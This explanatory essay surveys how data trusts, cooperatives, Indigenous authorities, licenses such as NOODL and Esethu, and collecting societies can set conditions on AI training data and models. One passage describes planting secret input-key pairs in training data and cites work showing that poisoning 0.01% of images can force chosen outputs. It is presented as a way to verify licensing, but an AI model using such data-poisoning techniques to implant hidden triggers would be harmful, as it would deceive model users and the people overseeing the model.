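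### What the early trusts and cooperatives controlled

The best-known precedents mostly controlled who could use data and for which project. None applied a rule about a finished model's behavior in the way the association wants to.

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, let people keep health data in a personal account and decide study by study whether to share it. They could have an account without joining the cooperative, so supplying data did not give them a vote. Research projects that used the platform helped pay for it. One was an app, launched in 2018, in which people with pollen allergies recorded their symptoms for researchers in Zurich. Account holders could refuse or leave a study, which gave them control over access to their data but no continuing say over any algorithm that the researchers built with it.

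Salus Coop, which began in Barcelona in 2017, came closer. It worked with members of the public on a license for health data that allowed only health-related research by organizations serving the general interest, and required researchers to share their results free of charge. Members could change or cancel access. The license therefore included a use rule, covering both the data and the findings. But its terms were written for studies, and a hospital that later bought a diagnostic model trained on the data would not have signed them.

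The US cooperative Driver's Seat served ride-hailing and delivery drivers, who already worked under algorithms. From 2019 it collected their data through an app, showed them what they really earned per hour, and planned to sell combined data to city agencies and share the profits with its members. This information could help drivers choose their hours, but it gave the cooperative no control over the software that set their pay, because Uber and Lyft had their own records of every trip and did not need the drivers' copies.

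The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran three government-funded data trust pilots in early 2019, covering the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and parking and energy data in the London borough of Greenwich. The wildlife pilot considered pooling images to train software that would help border officers recognize illegal animal products, so a body with rules about the software would have been useful. But the pilots were feasibility studies that lasted a few months and produced reports and recommendations rather than working trusts.

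Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed the most ambitious conditions. In 2017 it won the right to plan a neighborhood on Toronto's waterfront, where sensors would collect data in streets and buildings. In 2018 it proposed an independent trust to control this data. Its 2019 plan would have required organizations to apply to the trust before collecting or using the data, under guidelines that included principles for responsible AI.

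But residents had not asked for this trust, and critics objected that a company was designing its own regulator. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser in 2018 after learning that other companies might not have to remove identifying details from data when they collected it. Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge, got the trust dropped in October 2019, before the trust had ruled on any applications. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project in May 2020.

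### A public trust over training data

A body that controls the recordings of 140 people can at most influence a specialist model. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a national trust large enough to bargain with the developers of general-purpose models. It would collect text and images from the web, and paid workers' ratings of models' answers, and license this data to commercial developers for a share of revenue. People could transfer their data from companies such as Google to the trust, or the government could make the companies hand it over. The trustees would represent a range of social groups and report to the legislature.

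Unlike most of the earlier bodies, this trust would attach conditions to the finished model. It could require a developer to offer the model only through an API that limits how fast customers can send requests, which would make it harder to produce junk text in bulk. It could also demand audits of the model's output quality and of the filters that catch bad material. The royalties would support people whose work the models use or replace. Chan and colleagues cite a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs that goes to artists.

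The trust could not realistically ban web scraping, so developers would promise to use only its data. Chan and colleagues suggest three checks on that promise. First, the trust would hide pairs of inputs and secret keys in the data, and a model trained on the data should answer each input with its key. Earlier research showed that changing 0.01% of a set of captioned images could make a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture.

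A developer could pass this first check and still have used other data. For the second check, the developer would therefore have to save copies of the model at intervals during training. The trust would repeat some of the training steps between copies and see whether it got nearly the same weights. For the third check, the company that rents out the computers would compare the digital fingerprint of the model customers use with that of the approved version.

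Chan and colleagues acknowledge that developers might be able to dilute the hidden signatures, that no method of choosing which training steps to repeat has a formal guarantee, and that the computing would be expensive. If a developer runs the model on its own machines and keeps the weights secret, the trust can do little to verify the model.

The proposal's bigger problem is that it depends on developers needing the trust. Developers can collect much of the web themselves, and Chan and colleagues expect that data generated by models may increasingly replace data from people. They therefore suggest founding the trust early. But unless a law obliges developers to use it, even an early trust would offer them restricted access to material they can get without restrictions.

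They also worry that companies or governments might capture the trust. For example, a government could press it to remove politically inconvenient facts from the training data. They suggest that the trust keep part of the royalties so that it depends less on public money. This creates a different conflict of interest, because a trust funded by a share of revenue loses money whenever one of its conditions reduces sales.

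The trustees of a national trust would also answer to a legislature in which the 6,000 speakers have little or no representation. Chan and colleagues allow for smaller trusts alongside the national one, and the association would be better off keeping its archive in one of those.

### Licenses and platforms

A group can also use a shared license and someone else's infrastructure. In *Open Licensing and Data Trust for Personal and Non-Personal Data*, Benhamou and Dulong de Rosnay propose a single copyright license that would cover copyrighted works, personal data and technical data. A community could protect its political values by limiting use to certain people or groups. Data trusts would govern and monitor the use of the material, a role based on that of collecting societies.

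This suits the association's tapes, on which a single hour may contain a song, a recipe and someone's medical history. With a standard license, the association would also not have to draft everything itself. But the rights covered by a single license would still follow different rules. If a speaker in Europe withdraws her consent, the copyright permission for the same recording does not automatically end. The license would need terms for what happens then to the recording and to a model already trained on it. Other communities could also choose incompatible restrictions, making it hard for a developer to combine their data.

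Mozilla Data Collective is a working platform for this kind of exchange. It grew partly out of Mozilla's Common Voice project. More than half a million people have contributed to Common Voice, mostly by recording speech, and some of the communities involved began to ask who profited from the open data. The platform opened in November 2025. By June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026), it hosted hundreds of datasets covering more than 300 languages, including oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon.

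Contributors can share data openly, limit it to research or education, restrict it to certain places or ask for payment. They can also approve each request for access. The platform passes on to communities the full amount of any fee they charge, and downloaders pay a separate fee for running costs. In June, the system for setting prices was not yet in place. The organization is a British social enterprise whose constitution ties it to its mission, and it began with a $10 million commitment from the Mozilla Foundation.

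The platform would give the association hosting, model licenses and a way to find customers. The association could refuse a company it distrusted, and a research-only license would also be a use rule. But its control over access would end once a company downloaded the data, and it would still have to write its rule about ceremonial speech into a license and check that the model followed it. The platform also doesn't supply a mandate to speak for the community. Its staff review every organization and dataset and reject copyrighted material from uploaders who lack the necessary rights, but someone can have every right to upload a tape without having that mandate.

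### Members, money and replaceable data

Most of these bodies have trouble getting people to join. Someone who shares data for a hay fever study may not want to attend a cooperative's annual meeting, and Chan and colleagues expect that even a public trust would suffer from inertia and ignorance if joining were voluntary. A speaker also benefits from a rule against surveillance whether or not she joins the association that negotiated it.

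A small membership makes it harder to pay for the work. Suppose the association spends €25,000 a year on a part-time coordinator and €5,000 a year on testing the model. If all 6,000 speakers joined, annual dues of €5 each would cover the cost. If 300 joined, they would each have to pay €100 a year, and many would leave. Over a ten-year license, the association would spend €300,000, or €750 for every hour of tape, not including any payments to speakers.

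The company may well refuse to pay that much if ten hours from a radio station would give it a tolerable model. A seller can't charge much or set many conditions for data that the buyer can replace. Driver's Seat had the same problem. The association's best response is to offer services that are harder to copy. Its members can correct transcripts, judge whether the model handles everyday speech properly and record new material as the language changes. These services also give the company a reason to keep dealing with the association after training the model.

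Whoever pays can also influence the managers. If the company's annual fee covers the coordinator's salary, she will hesitate to report a breach that could end the license. The association would be safer asking the company for the testing money in advance and keeping it in a separate account. Grants avoid this conflict but run out, and a foundation that pays for a launch may not pay for filter checks in the eighth year. An association that cannot fund the checks for the full term of a license should ask for fewer rules or a shorter license.

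### Applying the five tests

A trust has a mandate only from the people who transferred rights to it, and a cooperative only from the members who joined and voted, so neither legal form passes the tests of authority on its own. If 300 speakers join a cooperative, it can negotiate for those 300 but should not tell the company that it represents the other 5,700. It can seek a wider mandate from an open community meeting, but in Europe each living speaker must still decide about her own personal data when its use depends on consent.

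Members can hold the board to account more easily in a cooperative, since they can vote it out without hiring a lawyer. Beneficiaries of a trust may have a stronger legal claim against a disloyal trustee, but a court case could cost more than the archive earns. A trust deed that lets beneficiaries elect and dismiss trustees would largely solve this.

Neither a data trust nor a data cooperative widens the range of rules a group may make, so a rule against criticizing a religion would still fail. A public trust has a broader claim because it acts for everyone in the country. Its power to audit the quality of a model's output still needs firm limits, because trustees who can reject junk text might also be tempted to reject opinions they dislike.

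Being fair to outsiders is particularly hard for trusts. Trustees who owe undivided loyalty to the speakers may feel unable to relax the ceremonial filter, even when it wrongly blocks people who pray in a related language. The deed should therefore allow or require trustees to consider outsiders affected by their rules. A cooperative's members can vote to make such concessions.

A cooperative's rules are also easier to change than a trust's, which makes it easier for a company to get them changed by offering members money. The association could sensibly start as a cooperative and let an ordinary majority tighten any rule, but require two votes a year apart to loosen the rules on ceremonies or surveillance. The delay would give opponents time to organize, and the company's offer might look less generous by the second vote.

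## Working under Indigenous and language-community authority

A cooperative can negotiate only for its members, but the council of an Indigenous nation can speak for everyone who belongs to the nation, including children, emigrants and people who voted for somebody else. If the 6,000 speakers in the invented case are an Indigenous nation with a council, the company should deal with the council, even if it has signed forms from the recorded speakers. The association needs the council's approval too, because recording people for thirty years does not give it the authority to decide for them.

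### The CARE principles applied to a speech model

Scientists who share data often follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* explains that such principles encourage sharing but ignore power differences and the history behind them. Participants at a workshop in Botswana drafted the CARE principles in 2018 to complement FAIR, and Carroll and colleagues set them out in a 2020 paper.

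Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should be able to use their data to innovate and to govern themselves with better information, and should receive a fair share of any value that others create from it. A payment to the association would cover only part of this. The company could also let the community search the archive with the finished model for free, and let a local firm build a dictation app on the model.

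Authority to control covers a people's right to free, prior and informed consent, its access to data that others hold about it, and its power to make rules for that data. The company would have to ask for consent before training the model, while a refusal could still change something. It would give the community the corrected transcripts and accept the elders' decision about which speech is ceremonial. Carroll and colleagues wrote about data, so a people that wants authority over a finished model has to extend their argument. The extension is much smaller for a specialist speech model than for a general assistant.

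The principle of responsibility requires those who work with the data to maintain a respectful relationship with the community, help it build its own skills and infrastructure, and support its language and worldview. The company might train and pay local people to check transcripts, even though sending the tapes to contractors abroad would be cheaper. It would also need someone to answer the association's calls after the product launch.

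The ethics principle requires a developer to judge harm and benefit from the people's own point of view, address imbalances of power and consider future uses. An engineer may consider an accurate transcript of a funeral chant a success when the elders see it as a violation. Carroll and colleagues also want a dataset's documentation to record where the data came from and what limits apply to later use. The company should therefore record a ban on voice cloning alongside the tapes, even if its present product only transcribes.

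CARE is a set of four principles, not a body or a license, so it has no members who could vote and no officers who could sign a contract or sue. A developer that announces its support for CARE has made no commitment to any particular people and still has to find out who can give permission. Two peoples could also apply the same principles to similar recordings, and one might publish them while the other withheld them.

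### Where the authority comes from

The first source of authority is a people's own institutions, such as councils, assemblies and elders. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that a charitable trust, Te Kāhui Raraunga, has worked on data for New Zealand's national forum of tribal leaders since 2019. The trust led the design of a model for governing Māori data across government, with support from the national statistics office, according to Te Mana Raraunga's *Public Statements & Newsletters*. Because the trust's authority came through the tribes, no Māori person had to register with it first.

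Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognizes this kind of authority. It covers a people's right to control and protect its cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions, and its intellectual property in them. That describes the ceremonial tapes well. But the declaration is not a treaty, and it doesn't by itself let a council sue a software company. Some countries have passed laws to give it effect. Canada's 2021 act, for example, requires the federal government to bring its laws into line with the declaration, but it places no such duty on developers.

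Treaties between a people and a state can go further. The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 upholds Māori authority over *taonga*, or treasures, which need not be physical objects. New Zealand law recognizes the Māori language as a taonga, and the tribal leaders' forum regards data as another. But Kukutai found in 2024 that the country had no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act did not recognize collective privacy. Kukutai thought Māori communities themselves might be the best defense against misuse.

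A nation with its own government can also enforce some rules directly. After the Havasupai learned what had happened to their blood samples, they banished Arizona State University's employees from the reservation. They could do this without a court, but it didn't give them control of the samples, which were in the university's freezers. Indigenous peoples often have a strong claim to authority over their data but few legal means of enforcing it against people outside their territory. A contract can place a legal duty on those outsiders, which is why several communities have written licenses.

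Authority based on individual sign-up grows with each signature and shrinks with each withdrawal. A people's authority rests on descent, history and custom, so it already covers members who have never heard of the speech model. Because those members can't easily leave, it matters more that they can challenge their leaders. Carroll and colleagues recognize both collective and individual rights to consent, so if the council approves a synthetic version of a singer's voice, the company must still ask for the singer's consent.

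Some language communities have no council to consult. Dholuo, for example, has up to five million speakers living under two national governments, Kenya's and Tanzania's. Such communities have to build a mandate from consultation, custom and individual agreement.

### How Te Hiku Media gathered its recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had a mandate long before it had a speech model. Five tribes collectively own the broadcaster, which began as a radio station in 1990. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) describes how staff interviewed elders in the local form of the language and recorded important community meetings, first on audio tape and later on video. In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that led the station toward digital work. They also confirmed its purpose of keeping the language passing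 from one generation to the next.

About 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, so in 2014 the station launched an online platform for its recordings. It later began transcribing interviews, but the work was slow, and in 2018 it won public funding to teach computers the language.

In NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona explains that a model able to recognise everybody's speech had to be trained on children, middle-aged people and second-language learners as well as elders. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022) describes the competition Te Hiku then ran to collect recordings. The team wrote to every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. One educator, Te Mihinga Komen, read 4,000 phrases.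 In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and Te Hiku collected 310 hours of speech with matching text.

Komen recalls that Te Hiku promised to act as guardian of the recordings while the speakers kept ownership. Few technology companies could have made that promise and been believed. The campaign had both individual consent and collective authority, because each reader chose to take part and an organization that belonged to the tribes took charge of the recordings.

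### The refusal to sell

Large technology companies then tried to buy rights to the data, but Te Hiku refused, as Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. Te Hiku's Peter-Lucas Jones pointed out that people had once beaten the language out of Māori children, and that companies now wanted to sell it back to those children's grandchildren as a service.

A company that cannot buy an archive can still approach speakers directly. In August 2018, the translation company Lionbridge was offering to pay Māori speakers for a speech recognition project. 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018) reported Jones's objections and the company's reply that technology often ignored minority languages.

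Some Māori disagreed with Te Hiku. Karaitiana Taiuru, who claims to have defined the term "digital colonisation" in 2015, wrote that only one of the definition's ten criteria could apply to Lionbridge, and that it could apply to Te Hiku too. Taiuru added that Māori and non-Māori authors had long made money from dictionaries, and that nobody had complained until a Māori business felt threatened.

A speaker who sells ten hours of recordings is selling her own voice, and Te Hiku has no obvious right to stop her. But if enough speakers do this, the buyer can build a model of a language that belongs to all its speakers, and the guardians of the main archive lose much of their influence over how companies use it. Refusing to sell recordings keeps only those recordings out of a model, because a company can still train on the language using recordings from other speakers.

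### The Kaitiakitanga licenses

*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku has written several licenses around the idea. Under the license for its data, Te Hiku acts as guardian, not owner. Anyone who uses the data must respect the people it came from, and any benefit must return to them. Te Hiku doesn't publish its Māori data, and it decides access requests according to *tikanga*, or Māori custom. It calls the license a living license and expects to revise it.

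A second license covers Kaituhi, a website that automatically transcribes Māori speech. People who upload recordings remain the guardians of those recordings. Te Hiku Media forbids using the site to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that rule, a company could run years of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train a competing model on the transcripts.

The third license is the most relevant to the invented association, because it governs what people do with a finished model. Papa Reo is an API through which outside developers can use Te Hiku's language tools. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* makes access depend on intentions that fit Māori customs and values. According to Kukutai, everyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools for:

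- surveillance or tracking
- building collections of Māori text or speech
- mining Māori data
- anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty

These are use rules, and they meet most of the conditions for a binding rule. The signer has a duty, Te Hiku has standing as the other party to the contract, and it can refuse or end access without going to court. Te Hiku is in this position because it kept the model as well as the recordings.

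Detecting a breach is harder. A customer who submits thousands of hours of radio is probably building a dataset, and the server's records could reveal this, but they wouldn't show why a customer submitted a single phone call. The last item on the list is also vague enough that a judge might struggle to apply it. That matters less to an organization that can close an account, but an honest customer can't be sure in advance what would count as a breach.

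Other institutions have adopted parts of this approach. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a government laboratory that uses the Kaitiakitanga License by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. Staff embed the license wording in each image, report or video so that it doesn't get lost. RNZ, the public broadcaster, published conditions for a project with Te Hiku. They rule out any reuse of the recordings beyond what the parties have agreed and provide for a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names that people no longer use.

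Guardianship leaves open who owns the data. Te Hiku told contributors that they still owned their audio. But The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* quotes the view that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective, and that individual ownership of data is a European idea. Taiuru (2021), in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, proposed five more licenses based on Te Hiku's, arguing that discussions of Māori data had typically ignored traditional Māori ideas of property. If a woman wants an advertiser to use her recorded story and her tribe objects, individual ownership favors her and collective ownership favors the tribe. A guardian should decide in advance which form of ownership prevails for each kind of recording.

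### Labels that carry a community's conditions

Many communities don't hold the recordings of their own people. The Library of Congress, for instance, has wax cylinders from 1890 with the voices of Passamaquoddy people, whose homeland is in northeastern North America. The tribe has attached Traditional Knowledge labels to the recordings. These are digital tags, managed through the organization Local Contexts, in which a community states where material came from and how others should treat it.

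Biocultural labels do the same for research data about living things, including genetic sequences. Kukutai describes ten of them. One confirms that a community has set consent conditions, another signals that the community is open to commercial use, and a third marks data in which several communities have rights. Three Māori tribes have applied such labels to a national database of plants, fungi and microbes.

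The labels have no legal force. Like the preference signals that creators attach to their work online, they depend on the goodwill of whoever reads them, and software that gathers audio for training may not read them. They still help a developer who wants to behave well, and they make it harder for any other developer to claim ignorance. An archive can give a label legal effect by making users agree to follow it before they download anything. The duty then comes from the archive's contract, so the community should ask to be a party to that contract or for the right to enforce it.

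Institutions have been slow to adopt the system even in New Zealand. In March 2026, the national museum, Te Papa, released documents that listed its license forms and its rules on access to Māori treasures as current. But its *Response to OIA request* (2026) described its paper on Local Contexts notices as "exploratory only, not current".

### NOODL and Esethu, clause by clause

Okorie and Omino, the two lawyers who led work on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), wanted to share African data without giving the largest companies the most benefit. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025), they illustrate the problem with a story based on conversations with African researchers. Four friends spend months building a dataset for 20 languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that gives up all rights. A global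 company then uses the dataset to build a translation service that the schools and start-ups that contributed can't afford.

The lawyers and their colleagues launched NOODL in Senegal in September 2024. Lelapa AI, a South African company, and several partners later drew on it for the Esethu license. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents that license together with an isiXhosa speech dataset. Both licenses set different terms for different users.

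| Clause | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets easier terms | Users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income | Researchers anywhere, and African businesses |
| What other users owe | A payment or another benefit, before they use the data | A fee for commercial use |
| Credit | Users keep the creators' names and copyright notices | Users credit the source and indicate changes |
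| Share-alike | Adapted data must carry the same license or a compatible one | The same, for research and other non-commercial use |
| Where the benefit goes | To the dataset's provider, who says what it wants | Into new datasets in isiXhosa or another African language |
| Breach | The license ends, but revives if the user corrects the problem within 30 days | The same for the research license, a standard Creative Commons one |

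Under NOODL, a company can provide the benefit as money or in other ways, such as giving the community computing time, training its researchers or bringing them into the project as equal partners. The license lets the data provider choose, so a company in a rich country has to contact the people behind the data before it can start. This delay is part of the license's purpose, though supporters of open data usually see such delays as a drawback.

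CIPIT, a Kenyan law center that helped develop NOODL, summarizes its terms in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. The license defines a recipient as a citizen and resident of a developing country, though the term can extend to others, so a Kenyan student in Berlin would need to check whether she qualifies. A user who passes the data to a richer country must verify the recipient's location. The provider also agrees not to assert publicity and privacy rights where they would obstruct a licensed use, so a community worried about voice cloning should add an explicit ban on it.

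Sources disagree about NOODL's commercial terms. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products made with the data, but only outside those countries. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL: An experiment in equitable data licensing*, found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A start-up in Kisumu that wants to sell a Dholuo app locally should ask the data provider to state in writing whether it may.

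Esethu does the same job with two licenses. The public license allows research and other non-commercial use. Any business has to request a separate commercial license, which is free for African businesses. Rajab and colleagues count a business as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it is based abroad but its largest shareholding is African.

A contract between the dataset's two creators requires them to spend all proceeds on producing more data. Rajab and colleagues project that this could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume monthly revenue starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. The year's revenue would then total about 16% of that cost, enough to produce less than two more hours at the original cost per hour. The projection must therefore depend on much cheaper recording or many more paying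 customers, which makes it an unreliable basis for a community's budget.

### The dispute over easier terms

Tarkowski's assessment, which the think tank Open Future published in April 2026, is sympathetic to NOODL. The Mozilla Foundation, which had also supported the license, commissioned it. But the assessment covers the license's problems in plain terms, and one of the clearest is the line between rich and poor countries.

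At the time of the assessment, that line placed China under the easier terms. A large Chinese AI company could use the data without providing any benefit, while a small university in Portugal had to offer one first. China's average income was already close to the World Bank's high-income threshold. Once the bank reclassifies a country, existing users there have five years to comply with the stricter terms, according to CIPIT's summary.

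During the consultation on NOODL, Lelapa AI objected to the line because power is also unequal among developing countries. It wanted the line drawn between Africa and the rest of the world, as it is in Esethu. That solves the problem of China but puts a community group in Bolivia on the same commercial terms as Google. Other participants suggested different terms for different sectors, such as health. A test based on a company's revenue or computing power would better reflect the inequality that worries Okorie and Omino, though someone would have to check the figures. The association in the invented case has one archive and few likely customers, so it can avoid the difficulty by setting a separate price for each customer.

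### One dataset under NOODL

In April 2026 the only dataset using NOODL was DhoNam, a collection of 51 hours of Dholuo from 59 speakers. Researchers at Maseno University in Kenya released it in December 2025. The people who helped create it attended workshops on licensing and chose NOODL themselves. This was an unusually careful decision, since Okorie has found that many language researchers use open licenses without fully understanding them.

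The dataset's documentation is less careful than its license, NOODL. In Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025), users from developed countries are only "encouraged" to form partnerships that benefit the community, but NOODL requires them to provide a benefit before they start. The documentation also requires users to agree not to share the dataset again, whereas NOODL permits sharing on the same terms. A company that wanted to avoid paying could exploit either inconsistency.

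The documentation also contains the only rules about what a model may do. It forbids users from identifying the speakers, cloning their voices or training models that imitate them. These rules don't come from NOODL, which, like Esethu, mainly governs access to data and the benefits from it. A company could provide every benefit that the Dholuo speakers requested, share its adapted data correctly and still sell the finished model to a police force. A community that wants rules on model behavior has to add them, and Esethu's separate commercial license is a convenient place to do so because customers already have to request it.

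Enforcement is uncertain for both licenses. Tarkowski asks what a community could do if a company refused to share benefits, and concludes that NOODL would need a trusted institution to manage access and make sure users followed the terms. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may not even be able to trace people who misuse it. They suggest that governments set a standard for all developers who use other people's data.

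A developer who dislikes DhoNam's terms can also use other Dholuo data. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* contains 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, although contributors have validated only 30 of them. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces another openly licensed collection that includes the language. DhoNam is well documented and covers two dialects, which may still persuade some developers to accept its terms.

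### Applying the five tests

Te Hiku has the strongest mandate of these projects. Five tribes in the far north own it, their elders approved its direction at a meeting, and the readers knew what they were joining. But the other speakers of the language did not all give these tribes authority, and rival claims among tribes need a separate procedure. NOODL's drafters consulted widely, but according to Okorie's *It's the NOODL License* (2025) they engaged mainly with language researchers, funders and legal scholars. That is a reasonable way to write a template, but each community that adopts it must supply its own mandate, and 59 speakers can't supply one for five million. The isiXhosa dataset has eight paid readers, who can authorize the use of their own recordings and little more.

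Te Hiku's trustees represent the five tribes, so members who dislike a decision can take it up with their own tribe. A contributor from another part of the country can rely only on Te Hiku's promise. NOODL's creators expect community members to decide together which benefits to request, but Tarkowski notes that the license doesn't require them to. A provider could negotiate a grant for its own laboratory and call that a community benefit. Any community that uses the license should therefore write down who approves the terms and publish what each company gave.

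The bans on surveillance and cloning are clearly within scope. The ethics principle in CARE needs more caution, because Carroll and colleagues object to data that stigmatizes Indigenous peoples or portrays them mainly in terms of what they lack. A council could reasonably use the principle to stop a model from repeating slurs. It would go too far by telling a general assistant not to discuss corruption in the council, for the same reason that believers can't forbid criticism of their religion.

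Papa Reo's terms bind outsiders only if they choose to use Te Hiku's tools, which is a light burden while they have alternatives. The burden would be heavier if hospitals came to depend on the API, and a nurse would then need to know exactly what the vague last prohibition in the terms covered. NOODL's tiers are harder to justify to a poorly funded researcher in a rich country, so providers should ask such users for something small, such as corrected transcripts.

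The licenses differ most in whether their terms can be changed later. Te Hiku can change its terms as its communities change their minds, and it still controls the model. A NOODL provider grants rights irrevocably to everyone in a developing country who follows the terms, so a community that later regrets sharing its stories can't withdraw them. The association should keep the ceremonial tapes out of any irrevocable license. For the other 380 hours, it could ask the council to approve a license of perhaps five years, with the elders deciding what counts as ceremonial and each singer signing separately for the use of her own voice.

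## Licensing through a collective of rights holders

The council in the invented case can decide about ceremonies for the whole people, but it has no copyright in a living composer's song. Suppose the tapes include songs by twelve living composers, nine of whom belong to the national collecting society. The company wants one contract with the society to cover all the songs. The composers' power to influence the model's behavior through that contract depends mainly on whether they can still refuse to sign it.

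### How a collecting society works

A composer joins a collecting society by signing a contract that lets it license her songs. Under the European Union's 2014 directive on these societies, she can choose which categories of rights to hand over and can withdraw them with no more than six months' notice. A society that collects her radio royalties may therefore have no mandate to license her songs for AI training.

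A collecting society sets a tariff, often a share of the customer's revenue, and sells a license for all the works it represents. Customers report which works they used. The society deducts its costs and divides the rest under rules that its members approve at a general meeting. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), British societies represented more than 600,000 rights holders in 2024–25 and paid them over £2.5 billion.

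This system tracks money well, but it wasn't designed to track how customers use the works. Axhamn (2025) explains in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* that EU law requires customers to report only what a society needs to collect and divide its income. A society that wanted to know whether a police force was using the speech model would have to negotiate for that information separately.

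### Three ways of joining

Under an opt-in scheme, the society licenses only the works whose owners have agreed. If four of the nine members sign up, the company gets those four composers' songs, and the other five have refused by doing nothing. Even very large owners sometimes stay out. In December 2026, the Swedish music society Stim and the record industry body IFPI Sweden launched an opt-in license for music in podcasts. It covers about five million recordings, but Sony and Warner are not taking part (Boles, 2026, *Stim and IFPI Sweden launch podcast music licence*).

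The disadvantage of collective licensing is that the catalog is incomplete. Small creators often lack the time or knowledge to join, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), so a developer that buys the license still can't be sure it has all the permissions it needs.

Extended collective licensing laws apply a collective's agreements to rights holders who aren't members. The Nordic countries introduced them in the early 1960s, when broadcasters had agreements with music societies but also played songs by non-members, because checking every song would have cost too much. The societies promised to cover any claims for damages, but these broadcasts were still illegal until legislators extended the agreements to non-members. As Axhamn describes the model, the society must represent enough of the rights holders concerned and treat non-members the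 same as members, and non-members can opt out.

In the invented case, an extended license would cover the three composers who never joined the society, unless they objected. They might not hear about it in time to object. EU law requires a society to publicize such a license but not to tell each rights holder personally. Axhamn thinks a notice on the society's website should usually be enough, but an elderly composer in a village is unlikely to read it.

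Compulsory licensing takes away the individual owner's choice and comes in two forms. Under mandatory collective management, owners can license their works only through a collecting society, which may still refuse a license. Under a statutory license, the law permits the use and owners can claim only payment.

| Scheme | Can a composer refuse? | Can the society refuse? | Who can set behavior rules? |
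|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Yes, by doing nothing | Yes | The society, for works whose owners joined |
| Extended license | Yes, by opting out | Yes | The society, for non-members' works too |
| Mandatory collective management | No | Yes | The society |
| Statutory license | No | No | Only the legislature |

A collecting society can make it a condition of its license that a model not imitate its members, because it can withhold their songs if the company refuses. Under a statutory license, the company may copy the songs without the society's permission, so the society can only request such a rule. An extended collective license also covers songs by nonmembers, which gives the society more songs to bargain with but applies its rules to the work of people who did not help make those rules.

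### When no license is needed

In the EU, a developer may be able to train on a song without a license. The text-and-data-mining exception lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved her rights. For works online, she generally has to reserve them in a form that software can read. Axhamn concludes that the exception seems to cover machine learning.

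A national extended license can't override this exception. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, such a license could apply only to works whose owners had reserved their rights, so a composer who wanted no AI training on her song would have to both reserve her rights and opt out of the license. If she did nothing, the company could copy the song for free and ignore the society's rules. If she only reserved her rights, the society could license the song.

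Research organizations have a separate exception that rights holders cannot opt out of, and contract terms that contradict it are unenforceable. A university with lawful access to the tapes could therefore copy the songs for a scientific text-mining project even if its license forbade this.

Societies may also be selling permission that some customers don't need. Viveca Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, asks whether Nordic societies meet their legal duty to negotiate in good faith when their licenses cover uses that a copyright exception already allows. If they don't, a company might challenge any behavior rules it accepted in return for that permission.

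Spain tried to create an extended license for generative AI in November 2024 but withdrew its draft decree two months later, after authors' organizations objected. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work once its owner opted out. It didn't explain how they could do this with a model they had already trained and released.

### Stim's license for AI music

Stim launched its AI license in September 2025. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, according to *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. No second licensee appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

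Stim represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, but it didn't rely on their existing membership contracts. It asked songwriters and publishers individually, and the first version of the license includes only works whose songwriters and publishers agreed. For a selected catalog, the license also covers the recordings, which a developer would normally have to license separately from record companies.

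The main terms, which Stim sets out in its *License for AI services*, have quite different effects:

| Term | What it affects |
|---|---|
| The developer trains only on works in the licensed catalog | The model |
| Retraining or further training requires a new license | Later versions of the model |
| The service must list the allowed uses of generated music and forbid all others | Customers |
| Large advertising campaigns, television, radio and film need a separate agreement | Customers, and money |
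| The service must label its output as AI-generated | How listeners receive the music |
| An approved company must analyze which works influenced each output | Money |
| The developer pays for training and for the use of generated music | Money |
| Output must not erode the royalties available for conventional music | Money, and possibly the amount of output |

Only the limit on training material directly changes the current model. The model would produce the same songs without the attribution company. The published terms don't restrict what the songs can be about, so a customer could use a licensed model to write an anthem for a political party that some of the songwriters despise.

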